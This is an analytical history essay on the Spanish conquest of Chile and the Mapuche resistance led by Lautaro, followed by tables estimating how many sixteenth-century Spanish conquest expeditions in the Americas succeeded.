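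Almagro sent Gómez de Alvarado further south with 200 men. Near the Itata River, a large, unformed crowd of warriors met them on an open plain, and Alvarado's men routed them easily. By the usual count, two Spaniards died. But Alvarado found no gold or silver above ground, and Almagro's friends kept telling him there was no other Peru in the world. The army went home by the desert route in 1537, after a round trip of more than 1,000 leagues, or about 3,000 miles.

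Almagro was undefeated, but his expedition failed as an investment. According to Pedro de Valdivia, the next commander to try, Almagro and his companions had spent more than 500,000 gold pesos on it. Valdivia complained to the emperor in a 1545 letter (*Cartas de Pedro de Valdivia*, 2003 edition) that this money had only doubled the courage of the Chileans. They had watched a very large Spanish army leave, and they expected the next one to do the same.

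### The burning of Santiago

Valdivia had fought in Italy and served Pizarro in Peru. Pizarro gave him permission to conquer Chile in April 1539, but hardly anyone would go with him. The men who had been there with Almagro shunned the place, and Valdivia's friends thought he was mad to spend his fortune on it. He borrowed from merchants and raised about 150 men by his own account, or 170 by Góngora Marmolejo's.

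The Chileans knew that Valdivia was coming. He learned from prisoners taken on the road that Manco Inca, by then in revolt against the Spaniards in Peru, had advised the chiefs to hide their gold, clothing, llamas and food, because Spaniards who found nothing would turn back as Almagro had. The chiefs ate the llamas and burned much of the rest. Kokotajlo had found that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, but eight years after Cajamarca, people more than a thousand miles to the south had a fairly good idea of what Spaniards wanted.

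Valdivia founded Santiago in February 1541. The local people built the settlers' houses and worked for them for five or six months, but he thought they did so only to protect the crops standing in their fields. He hanged five of his own men for plotting to kill him. After hearing a rumour that Pizarro was dead, the town council elected Valdivia governor in the king's name, much as Cortés's men had freed themselves from the governor of Cuba.

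In September, Valdivia took 90 men to attack one of two gathering armies and left his deputy, Alonso de Monroy, in Santiago with 50 men, 30 of them mounted. The other army attacked the town and fought all day. Monroy's men drove it off at nightfall, after losing four Spaniards and 23 horses, but by then the whole town had burned down, along with its food and clothing. The settlers saved two small sows, a piglet, a cockerel, a pullet and a couple of handfuls of wheat.

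The next two years were worse than the battle. The local people attacked whatever the Spaniards planted, and they stopped planting maize themselves, living on wild roots and seeds so that the Spaniards had nothing to seize. According to Valdivia, a settler who had fifty grains of maize a day thought himself well off. Valdivia had half the men guard the fields and the town while the other half rode out to break up any gathering within eight or ten leagues. The Spaniards sowed the wheat and harvested twelve *fanegas*, perhaps eighteen bushels. They also built a wall of 200,000 mud bricks around a refuge for the servants and stores.

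Monroy and five companions rode to Peru for help. Valdivia had 7,000 pesos of gold made into stirrups, sword fittings and cups for them, partly to show people in Peru that Chile was worth going to. Four of the six died at Copiapó, in the north, and the people there took the gold and held Monroy prisoner for three months. He escaped by stabbing the chief, and came back with reinforcements almost three years after the rising began.

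Valdivia was writing to an emperor from whom he wanted favours, so he had good reason to make the hardships sound heroic. Still, the outline is plausible, and it shows how a small force could survive where the inhabitants would not feed it. His men grew their own food and stayed near it, which De Soto's never did, and a rich Spanish colony to the north could eventually send more men.

### South of the Biobío

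Central Chile became reasonably secure after that. *Weichafe* (Mendoza Pinto and Castro González 2021), a study of Mapuche warriors and firearms, attributes this to the Incas, who had ruled the country as far south as about the Maule River for some seventy years. On this account, the people there were used to obeying foreigners, and the Spaniards could take over existing arrangements. This is probably part of the explanation, but the people around Santiago had burned the town and then gone hungry for years to get rid of the Spaniards, so they do not seem to have been very used to obeying foreigners.

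The Mapuche further south had never accepted an Inca governor, and they had no king or capital. Zapater points out in *Huincas y mapuches (1550-1662)* that invaders outside Mexico and Peru also lacked the roads and bridges that had helped them there. Valdivia led an expedition south in 1546 with 60 men. They won a night battle near the Biobío, but he decided his party was too small for the number of people there and returned to Santiago.

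Valdivia returned in 1550 with a larger force and won two battles near the mouth of the river. *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, Disi Pavlic's case study of the war, reports that the Mapuche lost 3,000 men in one of these battles, at Andalién. That figure goes back to the victors and is probably too high. Valdivia wrote that in thirty years of fighting different nations he had never met such determination.

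Over the next three years Valdivia founded Concepción, Imperial, Villarrica and a city named after himself, started another at Angol, and built forts at Arauco, Tucapel and Purén. He gave one captain, Francisco de Villagra, the labour of more than 30,000 people. He set the Mapuche to work washing gold. Góngora Marmolejo gives a total of 800 workers, but a modern historian quoted by Disi Pavlic gives 20,000 at one site, and nobody has explained the difference. When servants brought Valdivia a large tray full of gold, he said he was now beginning to be a lord.

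Valdivia was running out of soldiers. He had sent two ships to look for the Strait of Magellan, and he had offended an officer newly arrived from Peru, who went home with more than thirty men. The garrison at Tucapel had six men.

### Tucapel

The rising of 1553 began locally. Academia de Historia Militar's *Combate de Tucapel y muerte de Pedro de Valdivia* (2021) reproduces the view that one community around Tucapel wanted to get rid of its Spanish oppressors, and that the others joined in as they saw it succeed. Alonso de Ercilla's *La Araucana*, the national epic of the war, has the chiefs elect a supreme commander called Caupolicán before the rising, but no document about the first events mentions him, and the leader named in those documents is Lautaro.

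Góngora Marmolejo gives the most detailed account. About a hundred men walked into the fort at Tucapel with their daily loads of fodder, in which they had hidden weapons. The six Spaniards drove them out, but the commander, Martín de Ariza, did not want to wait for a siege. He used an iron bar to kill the chiefs he was holding prisoner and left for Purén the same night, although Valdivia had written to say which day he would come.

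Valdivia was already on his way to Tucapel. He had left Concepción with 40 soldiers and the fort at Arauco with 36, and he expected 20 more from Imperial to meet him at Tucapel. He could have brought many more. Góngora Marmolejo explains that the Spaniards then thought little of the Indians and believed they did not know how to fight. He adds that the Indians learned to defend their land after they came to know horses and had dealings with Christians.

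One of them had had a great many dealings with Christians. Lautaro, whom the Spaniards called Alonso or Felipe, had worked for Valdivia as a groom. He was probably about nineteen. In Góngora Marmolejo's account he told the assembled warriors that Spaniards were as mortal as they were, that horses were mortal too, and that horses tired faster in the heat. He then gave them a plan:

1. The army would hide near a bare ridge by the fort and let Valdivia come right up to it.
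2. One squadron would block his path and fight while the rest stood and watched.
3. When the horsemen broke that squadron, its men would run down the steep sides of the ridge, where horses were hard to manage, and a fresh squadron would take its place.
4. When the horses were soaked in sweat, Lautaro would shout, and everyone would charge at once.
5. People from the surrounding country would close in behind the Spaniards and block every narrow place on the road home, on a signal of smoke.

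The Mapuche ambushed four scouts Valdivia had sent ahead and left a severed arm on the road for him to find. Agustinillo, a servant who understood the local language better than anyone, begged him to turn back, but Valdivia rode on to the ridge and found the fort still smoking.

Valdivia divided his men into three parties and sent in the first, which killed many of its opponents and suffered many wounds. The opposing squadron retreated down the slope and another came up. He sent in the second party, then charged with nearly everyone he had left. He asked his officers what they should do, and Altamirano answered that there was nothing to do but fight and die. Valdivia finally abandoned the baggage, hoping that the warriors would stop to plunder it. Lautaro had anticipated this as well. He left a few men to guard the baggage and sent the rest after the horses, which were exhausted by then.

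None of the Spaniards got away. Valdivia's horse sank in a bog, where warriors dragged him off it. He offered to take every Christian out of Chile and give 2,000 head of livestock for his life, but they killed him.

Since no Spaniard survived, all of this depends on what Andean and local servants said afterwards. Góngora Marmolejo heard it from a servant who kept Valdivia's clothes and slipped away dressed as a Mapuche warrior. He could easily have described the fighting and the pursuit, but it is harder to see how he could have heard Lautaro's speech the day before. A century later, the Jesuit Diego de Rosales wrote instead, in *Historia general del reino de Chile, Flandes indiano*, that Lautaro was still with the Spaniards when the battle began, then changed sides as the Mapuche were fleeing and rallied them with a speech. The *Crónica del Reino de Chile* (2019 edition) by Mariño de Lobera,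 a soldier who fought in these wars, also presents Lautaro as a traitor to his master at Tucapel.

The numbers and the date are also uncertain. Góngora Marmolejo's figure of 50,000 warriors is not believable, and modern estimates are 10,000 or fewer. Later writers raise the Spanish party to about 55 and add thousands of native auxiliaries, who barely appear in Góngora Marmolejo's account. Most books date the battle to 25 December 1553, but the nineteenth-century historian Diego Barros Arana puts it on 1 January 1554 in *Historia general de Chile* (2003 edition).

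The Mapuche tactics are better documented, because other Spaniards faced them within days and survived. Fourteen of the twenty horsemen from Imperial had waited two days at Purén and then ridden over the mountains to find Valdivia. Warriors let them pass and closed the road behind them. The horsemen turned back when they saw Mapuche carrying Castilian lances and Spanish clothes. They fought for about seven leagues through one blocked pass after another, on horses that could hardly move in the summer heat. Seven died on the road, and an eighth died of his wounds at Imperial.

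### Marihueñu

Villagra's army was a better test of what Spanish arms could do than a few dozen men who expected little resistance. He reached Concepción and took command at the end of January 1554, and on 20 February he marched south with 180 soldiers. Barros Arana calls them better armed and clothed than any force that had yet fought in Chile. They had six bronze cannon, the first used in the country's wars, and native auxiliaries from north of the river. The second in command, Alonso de Reinoso, had fought for twelve years in Central America and two in Peru.

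The coast road crosses two steep, wooded ridges with a narrow valley between them. Reinoso thought the empty countryside meant a trap and wanted to scout it properly, but Villagra would not wait. They crossed the first ridge, Marihueñu, without seeing anybody and spent a quiet night in the valley. That night, some of Lautaro's men felled trees across the path behind the Spaniards. The rest of his army, which Barros Arana puts at five or six thousand, waited on the second ridge.

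In the morning the Spaniards climbed the second ridge and reached a small plateau, where a barking dog gave the ambush away. Reinoso positioned his guns and fired, killing many warriors, but the others did not retreat. A cavalry charge scattered the leading squadrons down the slopes, where the horses could not follow, but new squadrons took their place. The Mapuche also pulled riders from the saddle with a weapon the Spaniards had never seen, a running noose of twisted vine on a long pole. They brought Villagra down with one, and his men barely saved him.

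The Spaniards were not yet losing when they saw what looked like another army moving in the valley behind them. An old chronicler thought it was a column of women and children carrying long poles. The sight frightened the Spaniards, who could see they had only one way home. During a lull the warriors rested and ate. Then they rushed the cannon, killed some of the gunners and dragged the guns away.

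The retreat soon turned into a rout. At the top of the first ridge the Spaniards ran into the barricades, with fresh warriors behind them. Some took a wrong turning onto a footpath down the sea cliff and fell with their horses onto the rocks. After five hours of fighting the remaining horses could barely trot, and men on foot caught up with them. When the survivors counted themselves at the Biobío that night, 96 of the 180 were missing, though other accounts give about 84. De Soto had lost about 20 men at Mabila, where he also walked into a trap.

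The people of Concepción heard a false report that the Mapuche were crossing the river and fled to Santiago without checking it. Lautaro's men plundered and burned the town. The Spaniards had already abandoned Villarrica, Angol, Purén and Arauco, though Imperial and Valdivia held out.

The colonists made all this worse by quarrelling over who should succeed Valdivia. His will named three men, of whom the first was in Spain, the second was across the Andes, and the third was Villagra. The council at Santiago chose somebody else without opening the will, and announced that anyone who sent an uninspected letter out of the city would lose his right hand. The next day its members read the will and swore to keep it secret. Many people believed that Villagra gave up Concepción so easily because he was in a hurry to press his claim in Santiago.

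### What Lautaro knew, and what he could not do

Lautaro's methods were suited to fighting Spanish cavalry. A few dozen armoured horsemen could break almost any body of men on foot, but only until their horses tired, and they had no fresh ones. Lautaro had thousands of men and was willing to lose some to exhaust the horses, so he sent in one squadron after another. He chose ridges with steep sides so that a beaten squadron could escape down them. The blocked roads turned a Spanish defeat into a massacre because the cavalry could no longer ride away. The nooses were the only new equipment required, but the plan depended on someone who had looked after horses for years and knew how quickly they tired.

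Kokotajlo attributes the great conquests largely to experience that the Spaniards had and their opponents lacked. In Chile the Spaniards no longer had this advantage. Valdivia and Reinoso were as experienced as any Spaniards in the Americas, but fighting Indians who broke and ran had taught them to march with too few men. Villagra met an army with reserves, prepared obstacles and a plan for the pursuit, eighteen years after Alvarado had met a disorganised crowd on an open plain in 1536.

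But Lautaro could not hold his army together. At Arauco, just after Tucapel, the local people faithfully carried the retreating Spanish garrison's luggage and joined the rising only after the Spanish had left. Barros Arana thought this was the best evidence of how little unity the Mapuche had. According to Mendoza Pinto and Castro González, the Mapuche lived in small independent family groups. When several groups fought together, they elected a war leader, called a *toqui*, whose authority ended with the campaign. After Valdivia's death Lautaro urged the chiefs to keep fighting, but many saw no need. They had killed the governor and collected their plunder, so they went home.

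Famine and an epidemic followed the victories of 1554. Lautaro marched north towards Santiago in 1556 and 1557 with perhaps a few hundred of his own men and some allies from the country he passed through. At dawn on 30 April 1557, Villagra led 120 Spaniards and native auxiliaries in a surprise attack on Lautaro's fortified camp on the Mataquito River. Lautaro and at least 250 of his men died. The attackers lost one Spaniard and a large part of their auxiliaries. The Spaniards put Lautaro's head on a stake in Santiago.

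Lautaro, who had beaten two Spanish armies by choosing the ground, lost in 1557 because the Spaniards decided when to fight. His death limits what one can claim for him. More than three years after Tucapel, the Spaniards could still destroy a Mapuche army if they caught it in one place and unprepared.

### Horses, pikes and gunpowder

The Mapuche went on learning without him, and they copied some Spanish advantages much more successfully than others.

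Pikes were the easiest European weapon for the Mapuche to adopt. Warriors cut long ones from the wood of the *alerce*, a Chilean conifer, hardened the points in fire, and stood in close squares like European infantry. They took steel swords, lances and armour from the Spanish dead but never learned to make them. By 1629 one of their commanders, Lientur, could ride into battle in a Spanish helmet and breastplate with his sword drawn.

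The Mapuche also tried guns. In 1558 a new governor, García Hurtado de Mendoza, stormed a Mapuche fort at Quiapo and found many arquebuses, ammunition and five of the cannon that Villagra had lost. A chief, Lemucaguin, had used captives to train his men and had sent servants to barter with the Spaniards for powder. The council of Imperial reported with some astonishment that these men shot as if they had handled guns for years. However, the guns did no harm in the battle, where one chronicler counted only two cannon and seven or eight arquebusiers in action.

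In 1563 another Mapuche force appeared outside the fort at Arauco with captured arquebuses, but after that the guns became rare. Mendoza Pinto and Castro González think this was mainly because the Mapuche did not know how to make gunpowder, and a society that dispersed after each campaign could not keep up a supply. They give less weight to the old tradition that the Mapuche despised guns as dishonourable. Pride did play some part, because a warrior trained with one weapon from boyhood and wanted people to see whom he had killed. Mariño de Lobera thought that if the Mapuche had mastered the gun, there would not be a Christian left in Chile.

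The Mapuche countered Spanish guns by carrying planks four fingers thick to stop the first volley, attacking in heavy rain when powder would not burn, and having servants in Spanish camps steal parts of the firing mechanisms.

Horses made the biggest difference. From the 1580s the Mapuche rode in large numbers, having learned partly from people who, like Lautaro, had worked for the Spaniards as grooms and herdsmen. They bred the horses they captured and eventually owned more than the colonists did. Captured guns were less useful because they couldn't be fired once the powder ran out. The official Miguel de Olaverría told the viceroy of Peru that the Mapuche had realised that massed attacks against arquebuses led to total defeat, and had switched to fast mounted raids at night, which did more damage.

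They also changed their farming. Disi Pavlic writes that they responded to the Spanish habit of burning crops by planting small plots in remote valleys, keeping more livestock, and growing wheat, another import, because it ripened sooner than maize.

In his account of the war, the Spaniards won easily while the Mapuche fought great ritual battles face to face, and lost after the Mapuche took up guerrilla warfare. This fits the decades around 1600 fairly well but the 1550s badly. At Tucapel and Marihueñu, the Mapuche massed thousands of men and fought the Spaniards to a finish in daylight. They won by changing how they fought battles, without giving them up.

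The Spanish advantage shrank sharply between 1550 and 1554, recovered after Lautaro died and reinforcements came from Peru, and shrank again once the Mapuche had cavalry. Familiarity alone was not enough to drive the Spaniards out. The people around Santiago had known them for longer than the Mapuche had, and never expelled them. Neither did the Incas, though Quizo Yupanqui had worked out how to destroy a column in a mountain pass within four years of Cajamarca. The Mapuche also had country the Spaniards did not firmly hold, where they could raise horses and recover from a defeat, and they had no ruler who could surrender on everyone's behalf.

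Time also mattered, and Cortés and Pizarro gave their enemies very little. Cortés took Tenochtitlan 28 months after he landed, and Pizarro seized Atahualpa at their first meeting. Valdivia's men, however, had been in Mapuche country for nearly four years when Lautaro beat them.

### Curalaba and the cost of the war

Martín García Óñez de Loyola became governor of Chile in 1592. He had married an Inca princess, and twenty years earlier he had captured Túpac Amaru, the last Inca ruler. By 1598 he thought most of Chile was at peace.

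On the night of 22 December the governor camped at Curalaba, on the way to Angol, with about 50 Spaniards and some 300 native auxiliaries. Alonso González de Nájera, a soldier who wrote about the war in 1614, says in Disi Pavlic's translation that they turned their horses loose and all went to sleep without posting a sentry. By his account, 150 men from Purén who were out to rob a supply convoy came across the horses by chance, held a council, and attacked the tents. The governor died standing, with his coat of mail still in his hands. González de Nájera wanted to show the Crown how badly its officers ran the war, so he may have exaggerated the governor's carelessness. Mendoza Pinto and Castro González instead describe a charge by light cavalry under two chiefs, Pelantaru and Anganamón, whose force some estimates put at 600 men. Only about two of the Spaniards survived.

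The engagements with the best figures show how uneven the fighting was:

| Date | Place | Spaniards engaged | Spaniards killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1541 | Santiago | 50 | 4 |
| December 1553 | Tucapel | 36 to 55 | all |
| January 1554 | road from Purén | 14 | 8, including one who died later |
| February 1554 | Marihueñu | 180 | 84 to 96 |
| April 1557 | Mataquito | 120 | 1 |
| December 1598 | Curalaba | about 50 | all but about 2 |

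The three heaviest defeats together killed between about 170 and 200 Spaniards, a small number by the standards of European battles. But after Curalaba the Mapuche rose almost everywhere, and people who had been baptised and had worked with the Spaniards for years changed sides or died. By about 1604 the Spaniards had lost seven towns, more than half of the colony's settlements. The lost towns included Valdivia, Imperial, Villarrica, Osorno and Angol.

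The war also ended the system under which the king licensed conquests and let others pay for them. In 1600 the Crown agreed to send Chile 82,500 pesos a year for three years, expecting that to be enough. In 1606 it raised the subsidy to 293,000 pesos a year and kept it there for the rest of the century. If officials paid it in full, the subsidy came to about ten million pesos by 1641. The money supported the only permanent army in Spanish America, which mostly guarded a line of forts along the Biobío.

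In January 1641 the governor met the Mapuche leaders at Quillín and made peace. Spain recognised Mapuche independence south of the Biobío, and the Mapuche promised to support Spain against foreign enemies. Many of the Spanish women they had captured began to return, though some preferred to stay. Spain badly needed its soldiers and money to fight the revolt in Catalonia, so events in Europe, as well as Mapuche cavalry, contributed to the treaty.

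Americas Quarterly notes that raids continued in both directions during the peace and that the Mapuche crossed the river in force in 1655 to make the Spaniards keep to the terms. The Mapuche rose again in 1723. Historians disagree about when the war ended, and some date its end to 1655 because trade and negotiation mattered more than fighting afterwards. The Mapuche kept their independence until 1883, when the Chilean and Argentine armies finished conquering them.

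### The part the Spaniards kept

Spain kept much of Chile, though a list of the battles alone might suggest that it lost the country. Valdivia set out with 150 men and founded Santiago, which is still the capital. Enemies burned the town in 1541 but never again. The Spaniards held central Chile and La Serena in the north without significant interruption, and they kept Chiloé, beyond Mapuche territory, even after losing everything in between. They returned to the south after 1554. Góngora Marmolejo, who finished his chronicle in 1575, counted ten Spanish cities along 300 leagues of country, and most of the southern ones lasted for over forty years.

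Disi Pavlic cites one historian who thinks epidemics killed up to four fifths of the Mapuche, and another who thinks their population fell from a million to under 150,000. The communities just north of the Biobío, whom Valdivia had put to work in the gold washings, never recovered. These estimates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, they count against the idea that disease alone determined whom the Spaniards conquered. The Mapuche seem to have lost as large a share of their people as the Aztecs and Incas did, but they still had an army in 1641.

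Whether Chile counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on what we think Valdivia was attempting. He conquered a country with a tiny force, against people who had been warned about him. The Mapuche killed him when he then tried to double his territory, even though he had many more men than he had started with.

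## How many expeditions succeeded

I found no published success rate for the entradas. The closest thing to a full list is the contracts (*capitulaciones*) the Crown signed. José Luis Cortés, in *El esclavo negro, colonizador de América*, counts 75 of them in the sixteenth century and tabulates the 31 that dealt with bringing in enslaved Africans. He notes that not all the contracts achieved their aims, but he doesn't say how many did.

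The Crown expected some expeditions to fail and wrote this into their terms. In 1537 it let De Soto take 50 slaves at a reduced charge and promised him another 50 tax-free if he succeeded. A year earlier, Joan Pacheco had agreed to pay ten ducats for each slave if his venture failed, when an ordinary licence cost two.

The contracts are still a poor basis for a success rate, which has to be calculated from the expeditions themselves. Hernán Cortés sailed without a contract, and Valdivia went to Chile on Pizarro's permission alone, so a count of contracts would miss two of the clearest successes. Some contractors also never set out. Pedro Ponce de León obtained a contract for New Mexico in 1596, but Juan de Oñate led the expedition.

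### What to count

A usable rule is to count every force of at least 100 Europeans, under a Spanish commander or licence, that set out between 1500 and 1600 to conquer or settle a part of the American mainland that Spain did not yet control. Starting in 1500 leaves out few expeditions, since *De Colón a Alonso de Lugo* finds that contracts for discovery and conquest became common only from 1499.

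The rule leaves out trading voyages, because their crews had not come to conquer anyone. Merchants in southern Spain sent many ships to the Caribbean coast of South America in the first two decades after 1492, and Kicza notes that local people eventually destroyed the outposts these voyages left behind. Counting them would add many failures. The rule also leaves out the Caribbean islands, where Kicza thinks the Spaniards hardly had to fight a real war of conquest, and some small successes on the mainland. Juan de Garay, for example, refounded Buenos Aires in 1580 with about sixty men.

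Success is harder to define. A lecture outline from the University of Warwick quotes the historian J. H. Elliott's description of Spanish sovereignty between 1519 and 1540 as "more effective in some regions than in others". Two definitions cover most of the range:

- **Strict:** within about five years of arriving, the Spaniards ruled most of the people in the territory they had come to take, and Spanish rule there lasted at least another 25 years.
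- **Loose:** the expedition or its survivors founded at least one town in the territory that lasted 25 years.

The table below applies both definitions to 24 expeditions. It is illustrative and far from complete. The sizes are approximate, and some include settlers, servants and enslaved Africans as well as soldiers.

| Leader | Began | Target | Size | Outcome | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
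| Alonso de Ojeda | 1509 | Urabá, Colombia | 300 | Abandoned its fort | no | no |
| Diego de Nicuesa | 1509 | Veragua, Panama | 700 | Most died | no | no |
| Pedrarias Dávila | 1514 | Panama | 1,500 | Lasting colony | yes | yes |
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 | Aztec empire | 500 | Conquest | yes | yes |
| Juan Ponce de León | 1521 | Florida | 200 | Driven off | no | no |
| Pedro de Alvarado | 1524 | Guatemalan highlands | 420 | Conquest | yes | yes |
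| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | 1526 | Atlantic coast of North America | 600 | Colony collapsed | no | no |
| Francisco de Montejo | 1527 | Yucatán | 400 | Withdrew | no | no |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | 1528 | Florida | 400 | Nearly all who marched inland died | no | no |
| Ambrosius Ehinger | 1531 | Interior of Venezuela and Colombia | 170 | Leader killed | no | no |
| Francisco de Montejo | 1531 | Yucatán | over 200 | Withdrew | no | no |
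| Francisco Pizarro | 1532 | Inca empire | 168 | Conquest | yes | yes |
| Georg Hohermuth | 1535 | Interior of Venezuela and Colombia | 400 | Returned with heavy losses | no | no |
| Diego de Almagro | 1535 | Chile | 500 | Went home | no | no |
| Pedro de Mendoza | 1535 | Río de la Plata | 1,300 | Most died; survivors founded Asunción | no | yes |
| Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada | 1536 | Muisca, Colombia | 800 | Conquest | yes | yes |
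| Hernando de Soto | 1539 | American Southeast | 600 | Half died | no | no |
| Francisco Vázquez de Coronado | 1540 | American Southwest | 350 | Went home | no | no |
| Pedro de Valdivia | 1540 | Central Chile | 150 | Lasting colony | yes | yes |
| Francisco de Montejo the Younger | 1540 | Yucatán | 300–400 | Conquest of the north | yes | yes |
| Gonzalo Pizarro | 1541 | Upper Amazon | 220 | Returned with heavy losses | no | no |
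| Pedro de Valdivia | 1550 | Chile south of the Biobío | 200 | Towns lasted until about 1600 | no | yes |
| Tristán de Luna | 1559 | Florida | 1,500 | Withdrew | no | no |
| Francisco de Toledo | 1574 | Chiriguanos, Bolivia | 500 | Withdrew | no | no |

### The other expeditions in the table

Ojeda and Nicuesa made the first serious attempts to settle the mainland. Ojeda landed near present-day Cartagena, where he lost about seventy men in one fight, including the mapmaker Juan de la Cosa. He then built a fort on the Gulf of Urabá. Hunger and poisoned arrows killed many of the rest, and when Ojeda left to get help, he put Francisco Pizarro, the soldier who later conquered Peru, in charge. It was Pizarro's first important command. The two remaining ships could not hold all the survivors, so he waited until enough men had died for the others to fit.

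Nicuesa fared even worse in Panama, where shipwreck and hunger killed most of his 700 men. Ojeda's survivors had meanwhile founded a town at Darién, inside the area the Crown had granted to Nicuesa. When he came to take charge, the settlers put him to sea in a rotten ship, and nobody saw him again. The Spanish abandoned Darién in 1524, so it did not last long enough to meet even the loose definition.

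Pedrarias Dávila arrived in 1514 with royal money and orders to take control of these settlements. Over the next ten years his men subdued peoples as far north as Nicaragua, but Kicza writes that the colony never prospered under him and lived partly by raiding villages. Kicza dates its more secure period from the founding of Panama City in 1519, exactly five years after Pedrarias landed, so the expedition only just meets the strict definition.

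Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, marched into the Guatemalan highlands with thousands of Mexican allies. The rulers of the K'iche', the strongest kingdom there, invited him into their capital. He suspected a trap, seized them and burned them alive. The rival Kaqchikel helped him, but within months his demands for gold drove them into a war against him that lasted until 1530. By then he had controlled most of the other highland peoples for several years, so the strict score is again debatable.

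Montejo, another veteran of Mexico, needed three expeditions to take northern Yucatán. In 1527 he landed on the east coast, left two small garrisons and went exploring with about 125 men. He returned with about 60 to find that Maya warriors had wiped out one garrison and that only 12 of the 40 men in the other were still alive. On the second expedition his son occupied the old city of Chichén Itzá, but the Maya besieged him and forced him to escape. When news of Pizarro's treasure arrived, many of the remaining soldiers left for Peru. The son led the third expedition, founded Mérida in 1542, and gained the support of the Xiu, a ruling family with Maya enemies of its own. He put down a large revolt in 1546–47. The first two attempts had failed despite steel and horses, and the family might never have won if it had lacked the money or stubbornness for a third.

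Outside Mexico and Peru, Jiménez de Quesada's expedition best supports Kokotajlo's argument. He left the Caribbean coast in April 1536 with about 800 men. Within a year, disease, hunger and occasional attacks killed about four fifths of them on the way up the Magdalena River. The 170 or so who reached the highlands found the Muisca, a farming people with plenty of gold and emeralds and two main rulers who were rivals. Within about two years the Spaniards had beaten both rulers and founded Bogotá. In 1539 two other armies, one from Venezuela and one from Quito, arrived to conquer the same country, but Jiménez de Quesada had already done so.

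Nikolaus Federmann led the army from Venezuela for the Welsers, a German banking family to whom Charles V had given the right to settle the province. Two earlier Welser commanders had looked for a rich kingdom inland and failed. Ehinger died of an arrow wound in 1533. Hohermuth spent three years on the plains east of the Andes, probably passed close to Muisca country without finding a way up to it, and brought back fewer than half of his men.

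Mendoza took eleven ships and 1,300 settlers from Spain to the Río de la Plata. Disease, attacks and hunger killed most of them within a year. Survivors went upriver to the Guaraní, who were at war with their neighbours and wanted allies, and founded Asunción, now the capital of Paraguay. Kicza calls the venture an "unmitigated failure" and blames it partly on inexperience, since a nobleman had recruited the expedition in Spain. Inexperience may well have hurt Mendoza, but the veterans Narváez, De Soto and Montejo also failed in the Americas, where they had all served before.

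Coronado led about 350 Spaniards and more than 1,000 Mexican allies to the Pueblo towns of New Mexico in search of rich cities. He took several towns by force, went on as far as Kansas, found no gold, and returned to Mexico in 1542. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, marched east from Quito to look for cinnamon with 220 Spaniards and perhaps 4,000 Andean servants. About 80 of the Spaniards came back. One of his officers, Francisco de Orellana, took a boat to look for food and ended up drifting down the whole Amazon.

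Toledo's expedition was unusual because he was the viceroy of Peru and could draw on the resources of a rich colony. In 1574 he marched against the Chiriguanos, a Guaraní-speaking people in the foothills of the Bolivian Andes. They retreated into the forest and avoided a decisive battle. Toledo ran short of food, fell ill, and went home without conquering them.

### The success rates

Seven of the 24 expeditions (29 per cent) succeeded under the strict definition. Mendoza's expedition and Valdivia's second also succeeded under the loose definition, which raises the rate to 38 per cent.

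In May 2020, Kokotajlo guessed without a list that there were one to two failures for each success. He was right under the loose definition and slightly too optimistic under the strict one. His later estimate, that half a dozen to a dozen parties had failed, was too low, since the table alone contains 15 failures under the loose definition and 17 under the strict one.

Under a much stricter definition, in which success meant ruling every part of the target within five years, Pizarro would fail because an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Pedrarias, Alvarado and the younger Montejo would fail too, leaving at most three successes out of 24, or 13 per cent. Few historians would use a definition under which Pizarro did not conquer Peru, but it shows how far the rate can fall when only the definition changes.

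The choice of expeditions also matters, because the table includes every failure in Florida and Chile that gets much attention from historians but leaves out several successful, less famous commanders. Pedro de Heredia founded Cartagena in 1533 with about 150 men, and Sebastián de Belalcázar took Quito the next year with about 200. Nuño de Guzmán conquered much of western Mexico, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba founded two lasting towns in Nicaragua, and Oñate established a colony in New Mexico that survived until the Pueblo revolt of 1680. All five probably meet the strict definition. Pedro Menéndez de Avilés meets only the loose one, because St Augustine lasted but did not give Spain control of most of Florida.

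Other expeditions also failed. Alvarado took about 500 men from Guatemala to Quito in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow, and sold his ships and army to Pizarro's side when he found that other Spaniards had got there first. Diego de Rojas died from a poisoned arrow in north-western Argentina. Orellana returned to the Amazon in 1545 with about 300 colonists, most of whom died. A rival beheaded Philipp von Hutten, the last of the Welser commanders, and Pedro de Ursúa's own men murdered him during his search for El Dorado. Adding all eleven expeditions raises both rates a little.

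| Way of counting | Strict successes | Loose successes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 expeditions in the table | 7 (29%) | 9 (38%) |
| Without Pedrarias, Luna and Toledo, who had substantial official backing | 6 of 21 (29%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| With the eleven extra expeditions | 12 of 35 (34%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| 14 target regions, first listed expedition only | 4 (29%) | 6 (43%) |
| 14 target regions, any listed expedition | 7 (50%) | 9 (64%) |

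The last two rows group the 24 expeditions by the region they attacked. The expeditions of Ojeda, Nicuesa and Pedrarias count as attempts on one region, as do the five to Florida and the Southeast, the three to Yucatán, the two from Venezuela, and Almagro's and Valdivia's first expeditions to Chile. Each of the other nine was the only one to attack its region. Peoples who defeated one Spanish expedition often had to face another. On the strict definition, the first expedition succeeded in four regions, and a later one succeeded in Panama, Yucatán and central Chile.

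Larger expeditions did not obviously do better. Only one of the three with more than 1,000 people, Pedrarias's, met the strict definition of success, compared with two of the three with fewer than 200, Pizarro's and Valdivia's. Six cases are far too few to show that small forces had an advantage, but large forces needed more food, and hunger ruined several of these expeditions.

### Two out of two

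Kokotajlo's score of "2/2" for attacks on the largest empires is correct if each war counts as one attempt. The score would be more impressive if both commanders had won on their first try, but they did so only in a narrow sense.

Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532, on his third voyage down the Pacific coast. The first left Panama in 1524 with about 80 men and turned back in what is now Colombia after months of hunger and several fights. The second began in 1526 with about 160 men and at first did little better. The governor of Panama sent a ship to fetch the survivors, and by tradition only thirteen chose to stay with Pizarro. He then sailed on with a few companions to Tumbes, an Inca port, where the inhabitants received him politely and he saw how rich the country was.

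Neither voyage attacked the Incas, so Kokotajlo can fairly leave them out of a tally of battles against empires. But they belong in a tally of attempts to get rich by conquest on that coast, of which one out of three succeeded. The second voyage was also large enough for the table, and including it would reduce the strict rate to 7 out of 25, or 28 per cent.

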